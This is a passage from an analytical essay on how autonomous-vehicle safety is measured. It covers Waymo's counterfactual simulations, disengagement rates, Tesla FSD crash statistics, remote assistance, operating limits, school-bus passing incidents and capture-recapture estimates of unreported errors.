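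Some results depend on an assumption about how a particular person would have reacted. In one case a driver was coming towards a Waymo on the wrong side of the road at night. In the simulation the Waymo stopped in its lane, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the driver was badly impaired or tired and would not have reacted. That seems reasonable, but if the driver had reacted in time, one of the eight most severe events would have been a near-miss.

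A more general weakness is that the models give one fixed response to each situation, although real people's responses vary. Suppose nine drivers in ten would brake in time, and the tenth is looking at a phone and would not. Over 100 such takeovers, a model of a typical driver would predict no contacts, when the right estimate is ten. A model can also overestimate contacts if its driver crashes where many real drivers would have swerved clear.

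Even tiny errors of this kind could matter because there were so many takeovers. If 27 contacts are less than 0.1% of the disengagements in these miles, there were more than 27,000 disengagements. If the ones that Waymo cleared had an average contact risk of one in a thousand, they would add 27 or more contacts and at least double the number that safety drivers prevented. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest improving the method by assigning probabilities to several possible outcomes.

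Waymo also ran the reaction models only after finding an overlap, so the models could rule out a suspected contact but not add one. They would miss, for example, a collision with a cyclist who was startled by the car's simulated path and swerved into it. The severity grades cover only the initial impact, not any second collision that follows.

Schwall and colleagues say that 6.1 million miles is too few to draw meaningful conclusions about the worst crashes, those rated S2 or S3. The study found none, so the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about one per 2 million miles, if the simulations are right.

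The results describe Waymo's software in 2019. Waymo has since driven enough miles without safety drivers that its crash record shows much more directly what happens when nobody in the car can take over, though remote staff may still help. Counterfactual simulation is now most useful for fleets that don't yet have such a record.

### Simulation since 2020

Later research has addressed some of these weaknesses, mostly by generating test scenarios instead of replaying a fleet's takeovers. In *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), simulated drivers gradually become aware of a risk and then make an emergency response. Unlike Waymo's fixed responses, their reaction times and braking vary as they do in real crashes.

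Newer methods are not always more realistic. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) describes simulations that start from recorded crashes, but the other vehicle follows a predetermined path whatever the automated car does, so they omit Waymo's reaction step. Their advantage is a finer scale of outcomes, based on the minimum value of a form of time to collision. Zero is a crash and anything above that, up to half a second, is a near-crash, so the scale distinguishes a car that escapes narrowly from one that was never in danger.

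Researchers can also try to estimate $r$ without using takeovers, by running the software in simulated traffic with no safety driver. The simulated people have to make mistakes for this to work. The method in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) includes human errors such as inattention, at rates chosen to match the frequency, types and locations of crashes in Michigan data. A follow-up, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), explains that this adjustment assumes an error causes twice as many crashes if people make it twice as often. The 2025 test leaves out runs in which the automated car gets stuck, so its crash rate does not measure how often cars block the road.

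In about 6,000 simulated runs in *TeraSim* (2025), the driving program Autoware Universe crashed about once every 240 miles, compared with once every 540,000 miles for an average human driver. The simulator gave the program the exact position of everything around it, so the crashes did not come from failures to see. If those rates were accurate, safety drivers would have to prevent about 99.96% of the program's crashes to bring a supervised fleet down to the human rate. A real fleet with such software would need frequent takeovers, but its crash record could still look ordinary.

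*Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* points out that even with a perfect simulator, engineers still need to know which rare events to put into it. This is a drawback of generated traffic. Waymo's replays of real takeovers avoided it because they began with scenes that its cars had encountered.

### Disengagements per mile

A simpler approach is to divide a fleet's miles by its disengagements and treat the result as a safety score. California collected such counts from companies that tested there until it ended its disengagement reports. The score mixes the software's faults with the habits of the people supervising it.

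Suppose two companies run identical software on the same streets. One tells its safety drivers to take over at the first doubt, and they do so every 200 miles. The other tells them to wait until a crash looks likely, and they take over every 5,000 miles. If the score is miles between takeovers, the second company's is 25 times higher. It will probably also have more crashes, because its drivers leave themselves less time to act. A company can improve its score by telling its drivers to be less careful, or by moving its tests to quieter roads.

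Companies may also count disengagements differently. Schwall and colleagues counted every time automated driving switched off, for any reason, while California's definition covered only certain disengagements relevant to safety. By the broad definition, Waymo's cars disengaged at least once every 230 miles or so. In the simulations, a takeover prevented a contact about once every 230,000 miles. A comparison of disengagement rates would therefore almost entirely reflect the other 99.9% of disengagements, for which the simulations showed no prevented contact.

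Even within one company, a falling takeover rate can mean either that the software is making fewer mistakes or that the safety drivers have started to trust it too much. Simulated contacts are a better measure of progress if the company keeps its simulation methods and routes the same. Waymo used the rates of its actual and simulated minor events to track long-term improvement.

### Situations that people avoid

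Counterfactual simulation requires a takeover to replay. Often a person keeps the car out of a difficult situation, which leaves no takeover to simulate. Koopman and colleagues call this the human filter.

Their hypothetical example is an automatic emergency brake that works badly when an obstacle appears in a tight curve. People habitually slow down for such curves, so the brake is rarely needed there and its record looks good. An engineer might then use the same brake in a driverless car, citing millions of miles without trouble. If that car takes curves as fast as its tyres allow, rather than slowly enough to stop within the visible distance, it will depend on the brake in the curves where it works badly.

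The filter also affects which tests engineers choose. If they test an automated car on the situations in which people often crash, they may miss failures in situations that people handle safely every day, because those rarely appear in crash files. Engineers can use the Michigan data to make simulated drivers err at realistic rates, but the data are a poor guide to the ordinary scenes that might confuse a computer.

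In a supervised fleet, people choose when to use the automation. An owner who always drives manually in snow will never have to take over from the software in snow. The $r$ in the formula therefore describes only the miles that people were willing to let the software drive.

### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

This matters most for Tesla, whose customers choose when to use its automation. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the person at the wheel has to watch the road and take over when necessary. *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*, on the French site Tesla Mag, reports Tesla's October 2026 update for North America, which covers the preceding twelve months.

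| How the car was driven | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla on FSD | 6.0 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.0 million |
| Tesla driven manually, without them (built before 2014) | 0.8 million |
| US average, as estimated by Tesla | 0.7 million |

The FSD figure comes from 1,579 major collisions in 9.48 billion miles. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another restraint, regardless of fault. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, even if the driver had already taken over.

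The five-second rule keeps a company from blaming the driver for a crash that the software had made almost unavoidable, but five seconds may still be too short. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds, and *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025) argues that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger. A longer window would probably add some crashes to the FSD total, but a window of any length would leave out the takeovers that prevented a crash.

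Tesla's most quoted comparison, with the US average, is its weakest. Two senators objected in a letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) that Tesla counts its own crashes by airbag deployments but takes the national rate from crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader group. The average American car is also much older than the average Tesla and lacks many safety features. In Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech*, ten of eleven traffic-safety researchers who had reviewed the method called it misleading marketing rather than serious investigation. Comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features avoids most of these problems and reduces the advantage from nine times to three.

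The choice of comparison group was also a problem in Tesla's earlier reports on Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system. Goodall (2024), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, examined Tesla's January 2023 changes to its past figures. For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla had originally reported 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles on Autopilot and 48.8 for manual driving with active safety features. It revised these to 21.6 on Autopilot and a single figure of 101.6 for manual driving, so the manual rate went from about twice the Autopilot rate to almost five times it. That was the most extreme quarter, but the revised manual rates were generally close to the old rates for cars *without* active safety features. This is odd, because Teslas turn on automatic emergency braking by default at the start of every drive. Goodall could not establish the reason, though missing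 data was one possibility.

Road type may account for the rest of Autopilot's apparent advantage. Goodall notes that before November 2022 people used such systems almost exclusively on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile. We can roughly estimate the size of this effect from later Tesla data. According to Koopman, Tesla's 2025 benchmark has about three times as many major collisions per mile off the highway as on it, and Tesla owners drive about 46% of their manual miles on highways. If Autopilot made no difference to safety and owners used it only on highways, its crash rate would still be about half the manual rate. In Tesla's original reports, Autopilot's crash rate was on average 43% lower than the manual rate, so road type alone could explain the whole gap.

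FSD is different because people also use it in cities. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of evidence for European approval, reports that 63% of FSD miles in North America in 2025 were on highways. By the same calculation, road type alone would make FSD's crash rate about 17% lower than the manual rate, while Tesla's latest figures show it 66% lower. *Article 39* also compares FSD with manual driving on similar roads, where FSD had 69% fewer major collisions on arterial roads, 50% fewer on busier urban streets and 40% fewer on local roads, which made up only 4% of FSD miles.

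Driving conditions can differ even on roads of the same class. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the manoeuvres, and that these may affect when people choose FSD. Koopman suspects that FSD gets the easier miles, citing reports that it switches off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for human drivers. People who pay for FSD could also be older and more careful, or live in places with better roads. Koopman also knows of several fatal crashes in which the car was too badly damaged to send Tesla any data. He concludes that a fair comparison might show FSD to be either safer or more dangerous. His conclusion may be too sceptical now that Tesla has published results by road class, but none of the published comparisons removes the effect of drivers choosing when to use FSD.

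Tesla did not respond to detailed questions from Reuters, but it argues on its website that the comparison within its own fleet is the most direct and valid one, because the same sensors record both groups. It presents the national average as secondary and accepts that its assumptions could push that estimate up or down. It chose towed crashes because it considered them the closest federal match to its own definition of a major collision. These are fair answers to the complaints about old cars and inconsistent records, but they don't address the possibility that people use FSD on easier trips.

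Tesla largely agrees with its critics about the driver's role. In the European evidence, Tesla attributes the low collision rates to the software, the driver's ability to take over and the system that checks whether the driver is paying attention. It calls judging FSD only by how well it carries out manoeuvres a "fundamental mischaracterization". The collision rate for the software and driver together is the relevant one for an owner deciding whether to switch FSD on, but it doesn't show whether Tesla could safely remove the driver.

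Under the catch-rate formula, the estimated collision rate of FSD alone depends heavily on the share of collisions that supervising drivers prevent. Assuming Tesla's comparison with its manually driven cars is otherwise fair, FSD alone would be as safe as a person driving a Tesla only if supervising drivers prevent no more than about two-thirds of the major collisions it would otherwise have. If they prevent 90%, FSD alone would have a major collision every 600,000 miles, more than three times the rate for a person driving a Tesla.

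## Who else keeps a driverless vehicle out of trouble?

A robotaxi without a safety driver still gets help from people. Remote staff answer its requests, other drivers brake when it pulls out in front of them, and its operator keeps it away from roads and weather that the software might handle badly. Any of these can prevent a crash, but the crash count doesn't show when they do. This help normally continues after the safety driver is removed, so a driverless record already includes its effect.

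### What remote staff can do

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. The vehicle usually contacts the staff first. Interiano (2026) explained in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks contact staff for help with problems such as an unusual road closure, and that the staff can only advise. If nobody answers, the truck should reach safety by itself, for example by pulling off the freeway.

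Waymo described a similar process in its reply. When a car encounters an ambiguous scene, it sends a request to a pool of staff. An agent with the right certification answers a question or suggests a path, and the driving software accepts or rejects the answer. The exchange takes seconds. The software stays in control throughout and usually resolves the question before the agent replies. Requests range from checking that the cabin is clean to finding a way around an obstacle. At Zoox, another robotaxi company, staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and see the software's planned next move.

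Tesla gives its staff more power. They can change the car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it remotely. Tesla said in its reply that staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can't drive it faster than 10 mph. Waymo said it had never used remote driving. Its agents can prompt a car that has stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February they had done this only in training.

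Remote staff are much less able than safety drivers to prevent a crash at the last second. At Waymo, a signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel between the car and an agent in the United States, or 250 for an agent in the Philippines, and the agent then needs time to look and respond. Waymo said that the car's requests for help aren't meant for avoiding collisions in real time. The software also has to detect a problem before it can send a request, so the robotaxi that misread a traffic light in the invented trip at the start would not have sent one.

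Remote help therefore conceals a narrower set of failures than a safety driver does, mainly those in which the software detected a problem. Without help, many of these cars would probably stop rather than crash, which can still be dangerous. The California State Assembly paper quotes a January 2023 letter in which San Francisco's transport authority complained that robotaxis had blocked traffic lanes for anything from minutes to hours. The authority thought it had heard of only a fraction of these stops, because most reports came from late at night, when few people were around to notice.

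Remote staff can also make things worse. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. Yet all seven companies whose replies the report summarises assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

### How often they help

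Waymo gave the most useful staffing figures. It had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. The fleet drove more than 4 million miles a week, which comes to about 340 miles for every hour an agent worked. Tesla and Zoox gave no staff numbers, and none of the seven companies disclosed how often its staff intervene.

The staffing figures put only a loose limit on the number of interventions. If each answer took 30 seconds, an agent who never paused could give 120 an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles driven. An agent who spent only 5% of the time answering would give six an hour, or one for every 57 miles. Waymo's staffing figures are consistent with both rates, and neither rate includes requests that the software settled by itself.

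Waymo called its request rate a trade secret and said the raw number is a poor measure of how well the software drives. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, argued that the companies' figures can't be compared because no standard defines them. These are reasonable objections to ranking companies by requests per mile, since a question about litter on the back seat shouldn't count the same as one about a closed road. But Markey also asked what share of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan. That share would be much more informative about safety, and the companies didn't disclose it either.

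Motional, which still had people in its vehicles, reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, but only about 6% did by 2026. Its software has probably become better at getting around such obstacles. Without the totals, however, we can't tell how far the number of these requests fell, because their share would also shrink if other kinds of request became more common.

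### Tesla's remotely driven crashes

Tesla used to ask the federal regulator to withhold the written descriptions of its robotaxi crashes. In May 2026 the descriptions of 17 crashes became public, and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that remote staff were driving in at least two. In one, the employee on board asked for help, and a remote operator drove the car up a kerb and into a metal fence.

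Later federal data brought the number of crashes during remote driving to five. The details below come from UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, except for the speed in Houston, which comes from Electrek (2026).

| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | Metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | Construction barrier | 9 mph |
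| May 2026 | Houston | Tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | Dumpster | 1 mph |

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla, counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes in the data up to September, 24 of them without a safety monitor in the car. A remote operator was driving in five crashes, and in four of those the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control. Two of the five reports mention the operator only in the written description, so a search of the form's operator field would find only three of these crashes. None of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 describes a remote operator driving at the time of a crash.

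These crashes happened at low speed, as expected given Tesla's speed limits. Remote staff sometimes hit things, but the rate can't be calculated because Tesla has not published the number of remote drives. Five crashes in 100 drives would be alarming, while five in 50,000 might be acceptable for manoeuvres in tight spaces.

How to count them depends on the question. They are weak evidence about how the software drives, because it was not steering. They belong in the service's record, because a passenger or passer-by could be hurt whoever is steering. An analyst who removes them from the software's record should still count the four times the car could not continue by itself. Otherwise the record would omit a software failure because a person then made a separate mistake.

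### When many cars need help at once

Remote staff can serve a large fleet because its cars usually need help at different times. In a city-wide failure, many need it at once, as when the San Francisco power cut described earlier left Waymo cars stopped in the road. The California State Assembly paper notes that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of such stoppages only from social media and the news.

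A hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars and 70 remote agents illustrates how help could run short in such an event. Each request takes an agent half a minute. On an ordinary day, every car asks for help about once an hour, which keeps 25 agents busy, so a car gets an answer almost at once.

Then the power fails in one city, and 500 of the cars there need someone to confirm that they may cross each dark junction. They reach a new junction after every two minutes of driving. Let $R$ be the time in minutes from a request to its answer. Each of the 500 cars then sends a request every $2+R$ minutes, and each of the others sends one every $60+R$ minutes. The 70 agents can answer 140 requests a minute between them, so the wait grows until

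$$\frac{500}{2+R}+\frac{2500}{60+R}=140$$

The solution is about three minutes, so every affected car would wait that long at every dark junction, probably with traffic queuing behind it.

If the fleet doubles to 6,000 cars, with 1,000 of them in the blackout, and the company hires no more agents, the wait rises to about 12 minutes. But on an ordinary day the larger fleet would keep only 50 of the 70 agents busy, and its cars would still get answers almost at once. The shortage of agents could therefore go unnoticed through years of normal service.

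A company can protect itself by improving the software so that its cars can handle a dark traffic light without help from staff, by keeping more staff in reserve, or by running fewer cars. Zoox replied that it monitors its staff's workload in real time and, if necessary, will make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more staff or move sessions to another centre. That should help when demand builds up gradually, but it would do less for cars already standing in the road when the lights go out.

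### Crashes that other drivers prevent

A conflict occurs when two road users will collide unless at least one of them changes speed or course. Suppose a robotaxi pulls out in front of a van. If the van driver brakes in time, nobody files a crash report. If the driver brakes too late, the crash is reported as a van running into the back of a robotaxi, and many readers will blame the van. To assign the conflict correctly, an analyst has to record who created it, who had right of way and who acted to avoid the collision, because the answers can differ and none of them can be read from a label such as "rear-end".

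The federal regulator investigated Cruise for a problem of this sort, after complaints that its cars braked inappropriately hard, which had led to several rear-end collisions. The California State Assembly paper reports that the regulator closed the case in August 2024, after a software recall. In each collision a human driver ran into a robotaxi, but the robotaxi's software had helped to cause it. When the following driver stopped in time, the same fault caused no crash.

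This explanation may not cover every rear-end crash. The Assembly paper cites *Analysis of pre-crash scenarios and contributing factors for autonomous vehicle crashes at intersections*, which found that 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Good driving can produce a share that high by reducing other kinds of crashes. If human drivers have 40 rear-end crashes and 60 others, and robotaxis have the same 40 but only 30 others, the rear-end share is 40% for the humans and 57% for the robotaxis. In Waymo's published comparison, described earlier, its vehicles had fewer front-to-rear injury crashes than expected from the human benchmark.

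Human drivers depend on other people's reactions too. Someone who drifts out of lane while reading a message often avoids a crash because the next driver moves over. Comparing crash rates is therefore still fair if other road users help robotaxis and human drivers equally, but they may not. A driver who recognises a robotaxi might leave it more room, while a pedestrian might step out in front of it, believing it will always stop. Some people do treat robotaxis differently. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised them by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

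The amount of help from other road users can also vary from place to place. Suppose a fleet creates one conflict every 10,000 miles and other road users resolve 99% of them. The remaining conflicts will cause one crash per million miles. On faster or busier roads, where people have less time to react, they might resolve only 97%, and the same software would then crash three times as often with no increase in conflicts. If robotaxis become common, the other vehicle in a conflict will also more often be a robotaxi with the same software, and a fault that leads one car into the conflict may keep the other from getting out of it.

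### What happens outside the limits

An operator's limits on roads and weather can prevent more crashes than anything the software does on the road. Relaxing those limits creates a problem because the safety record contains no data from the new conditions.

Tesla's driverless service has so far run mainly at low speeds in limited areas, and not on highways. According to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*, the median speed before the crashes in Tesla's 43 robotaxi crash reports was 1 mph, and the highest was 29 mph. A car travelling at 60 mph has more than four times the kinetic energy it has at 29 mph, so highway crashes could do much more harm even if they were no more frequent.

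AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* says that Tesla, in its October 2026 report, claimed no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles. That claim may be open to dispute. In September, a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas hit a pothole at about 29 mph with two riders on board, one of whom said they had sought medical care, according to a federal report summarised in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. Motorhead lists an injury crash that month among the driverless ones, and it is probably the same crash.

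Even if Tesla's count is right, 3.11 million miles is less than the 3.9 million injury-free miles needed for Kalra and Paddock's comparison with human drivers. Their rate for human drivers also covers all kinds of road. Tesla does test at higher speeds, but with a person at the wheel. In September, one of its Cybercabs, a car designed as a robotaxi, hit another car at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway. That crash is in a separate federal file for driver-assistance systems, and Tesla withheld the description.

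A worked example shows how much an expansion can change the risk. A hypothetical fleet has driven 20 million miles on city streets without a serious accident. Its operator has always paused the service in heavy rain. By the 3/n rule, the upper limit on its rate in dry weather is 15 serious accidents per 100 million miles. Suppose the true rate is 5. The operator then ends the pauses, and a tenth of the fleet's miles are now in heavy rain, where the software has never driven and its true rate is 200. The new overall rate is

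$$0.9\times 5+0.1\times 200=24.5 \text{ per 100 million miles}$$

This is almost five times the old rate and well above the old upper limit. The 3/n calculation was valid for dry streets, but it couldn't set a limit on the rate in rain because the data included no rainy miles.

A short trial would probably miss the problem. The fleet has a 78% chance of completing the first million miles after the change without a serious accident. Over the next 20 million miles, it would have about five on average, four of them in rain. To establish the same upper limit on the serious accident rate in rain as in dry weather, the fleet would need to drive 20 million miles in rain without a serious accident. With one mile in ten driven in rain, that would take 200 million miles in total.

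The operator can get evidence sooner by sending test cars out whenever it rains, with safety drivers at first. It can also report rainy miles and accidents separately, so that the nine dry miles driven for every wet one don't obscure the accident rate in rain. A new city poses the same problem, but it is harder to see because hills, road markings and driving habits all change at once, and nobody may know which of them matters.

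### When the record covers the whole service

A company can fairly reply that a robotaxi service includes its remote staff and its limits on where and when the cars drive. An airline's safety record likewise includes the benefit of air traffic control. Passengers want to know how often the service hurts people, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether the software found its own way around a fallen tree or a remote worker suggested one. Closing a flooded street to the cars before they reach it is good safety management.

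I would accept that reply for the service as it ran during the period the record covers, but the more important test is whether it still holds when the service changes.

A fleet's safety record remains a good guide only if the help its vehicles receive grows with the fleet and is available on bad days as well as ordinary ones.

Small fleets can have a level of human help that is impractical for large ones. In July 2026 Electrek cited counts of about 16 active Tesla robotaxis in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston. A company with 26 cars could assign an employee to watch each of them, but with 3,000 cars it would need 3,000 people on duty at once. Tesla says its staff connect only when a car or rider requests help, but the example shows why a small fleet's safety record may not predict how a larger one would perform.

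Waymo expects to need fewer staff per mile, and says software improvements have already reduced the rate of requests. If that continues, having fewer agents per car need not make the service less safe. Outsiders can't check this from the ratio alone, because a rise from 43 cars per agent to 86 could mean that each car needs half as much help or that each agent has twice as much work. The number of requests per mile would show which is true, and waiting times on the worst days would show whether the company has enough staff in reserve.

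The record is also a weaker guide when the software is used in a different product. Nuro says in its reply that it is developing its driving system for privately owned cars as well as commercial fleets. A robotaxi's record would apply to such a car only if the buyer got comparable remote help and the car could drive itself only where the robotaxi would have gone.

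## Which dangerous errors never become crash reports?

Waymo's driverless cars illegally passed stopped school buses more than 30 times between May 2025 and January 2026. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 passes by mid-January (School Transportation News, *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*). *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported another nine in Atlanta. None of these passes is known to have led to a collision, so they added nothing to Waymo's crash count.

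### How Atlanta and Austin found out

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm, and other drivers have to stop and wait. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo without a safety driver came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a bus that was letting children off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to the children, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side.

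NHTSA opened an investigation 25 days after this incident, on October 17, in response to a media report about it. The investigation's file listed one incident and no crashes. The investigators thought there had probably been other incidents, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

NHTSA moved faster when there was a crash. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The agency opened an investigation five days later. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) cites a report filed under the federal crash-reporting order as the reason.

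Austin's school district already had footage of Waymos passing its stopped buses, but nobody had looked for it. School Transportation News reports that all 519 of the district's buses have cameras to catch drivers who ignore the stop arm, and that the registered owners get citations by post. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the bus drivers had told the district's police nothing about Waymos, and the police reviewed the footage only after the Atlanta incident. They found passes going back to the first week of term in August, at least a month before that incident.

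The videos show that some of these errors nearly became accidents. Children were visible in seven of the first 19 videos, according to The Independent. In one case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

| Who counted | Period | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Austin school district | August 19 to November 14, 2025 | 19 |
| Austin school district | August 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 24 |
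| Atlanta school district | May 2025 to late January 2026 | 9 |
| Los Angeles school district | Up to January 2026 | None documented |
| Waymo, counting only citations it linked to the fault it recalled | September 25 to November 14, 2025 | 12 |

The Los Angeles entry comes from Education Week (2026), which also asked other districts and got no reply. A district would have no documented passes if Waymos always stopped for its buses or if nobody was filming. Austin's high count may therefore be due as much to its cameras as to how the cars drove there.

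Thirty-three passes without a collision are weak evidence of safety. By the 3/n rule, they rule out only a collision risk above about 9% per pass, or one in 11. The true risk is probably far lower. Waymo says the cars could still use their sensors to detect and avoid people during a pass, and there were probably other harmless passes that nobody recorded. But this record would not be enough to justify the manoeuvre near children.

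### Why the cars drove on

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by NHTSA. Its software had long included a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles such as school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road.

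The fault came from combining a new prediction method with an older rule about courtesy, each of which was reasonable on its own. It appeared only when a bus stopped for children.

Waymo found the fault partly through its own monitoring, which picked up a pass on September 22, the date of the Atlanta incident. The company later judged that pass to be the first known event caused by the fault. In October, its engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in the rate of such passes. Waymo installed the software repair on all affected cars between November 5 and 17, so the recall it filed on December 10 required no further work on them.

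According to the filing, Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault. Austin alone had filmed 19 passes by November 14, so at least seven either had another cause or led to no citation that Waymo included. Some probably had another cause, because Austin's cameras had already caught Waymos in August. The release didn't reach most of the fleet until mid-September, and Waymo dates the first known event to September 22.

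### Passes after the repair

Austin's count rose by 19 in the three months before November 14 and by five in the two months after. The winter holidays account for some of the slowdown. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. On November 24, Topka (2025) cited the district's count in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* and asked Waymo, on NHTSA's behalf, whether it would do so. Waymo refused the district's request, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

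One of the later passes resulted from the mistaken remote advice mentioned in the previous section, a problem the repair did not address. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but has no power to regulate, reconstructed the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, the software correctly stopped an empty Waymo for a bus on a four-lane street in Austin, before any other vehicle had stopped. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

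Five human drivers passed the same bus at the same stop, four of them before the Waymo moved. Waymo argues that its cars do better than people around school buses, and says human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year. Waymo may be right, but violation totals can't establish that without the number of times each group met a stopped bus. Waymo has said only that its cars have thousands of school-bus encounters a week nationwide.

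Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes another pass on March 25, more than four months after Waymo finished installing the repair.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair had worked. The agency's main finding so far, reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), is that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the repair was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, notes that the total is hidden, so the public still doesn't know how many incidents "most" means.

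Without the total and the dates, this finding doesn't show that the repair had no effect. Suppose a fleet passed two buses a week for 10 school weeks before a repair, and one a week for 30 school weeks afterwards. The repair would have halved the rate, but 60 per cent of the passes would have come after it. Growth in the fleet would raise that share further. Still, the recall was supposed to fix the problem, and passing a bus every week after the repair would be a serious failure.

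Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging, particularly in Austin, where every bus has a camera. It is weaker evidence elsewhere, because an illegal pass of a school bus leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the local system can process it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported that Atlanta's courts could not handle ordinary traffic citations for driverless cars, so an officer who saw a violation had to write a report instead. The police could still mail Waymo a notice with a $1,000 fine, and had done so six times. Schools also close for the summer, which covers a large part of the period since March.

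### Floods, smoke and hard braking

The school-bus passes are unusually well documented because Austin had already paid for cameras to catch human drivers, but most other errors happen where there are no such cameras.

In late April 2026 a Waymo drove into a flooded section of road in San Antonio. The car detected that the water might be too deep and slowed down but did not stop, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child*. Nobody was inside. Waymo recalled its software over flooded streets and removed roads with a high flood risk from its service areas while it worked on a repair. A lack of further incidents would therefore be poor evidence that the software can handle a flood. HeadTopics is a news aggregator whose account of the January bus incident differs from the NTSB's, so these details are less certain than those from Austin.

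HeadTopics also reports that Waymo cars drove into closed construction zones at least 13 times within five weeks that spring, before the highway suspension described earlier. Zoox also issued a recall in 2026, over smoke at an emergency scene. A robotaxi that gets in the way of firefighters can cause serious harm without a collision.

Some errors injure people without a collision. If a car brakes hard enough to hurt someone inside but hits nothing, a count of collisions will omit the injury. In September 2026 TechCrunch found that US workplace-safety data included injuries to test drivers from sudden braking. Those injuries were recorded because the drivers were at work, so a passenger with the same injury would not appear in the data.

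In the letter quoted in the California State Assembly paper, San Francisco's transport authority said it believed it had heard of only a fraction of robotaxi stoppages, partly because of the late hour and partly because many people who saw a stopped robotaxi would not think of calling the emergency number. The reported stops were concentrated downtown, at intersections and on transit and cycle routes. Robotaxis may stop most often in those places, or more people may be there to notice and complain.

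Accounts can conflict even about a large, obvious stoppage. According to the Assembly paper, the Waymos caught in San Francisco's power cut finished their trips, but HeadTopics reports that at least 63 of them needed manual retrieval and that one emergency vehicle was delayed for 40 minutes.

### Estimating what nobody saw

If two observers independently list the same kind of event, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many events both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

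Suppose that cameras record 40 dangerous errors by a fleet in one city over a year. Members of the public report 30, and 12 errors are on both lists. The public therefore reported 12 of the 40 errors that the cameras caught, or 30%. If people notice the other errors equally often, their 30 reports are also 30% of the total, which must be 100. In general, if the lists contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ events and share $m$, the estimated total is

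$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{40\times 30}{12}=100$$

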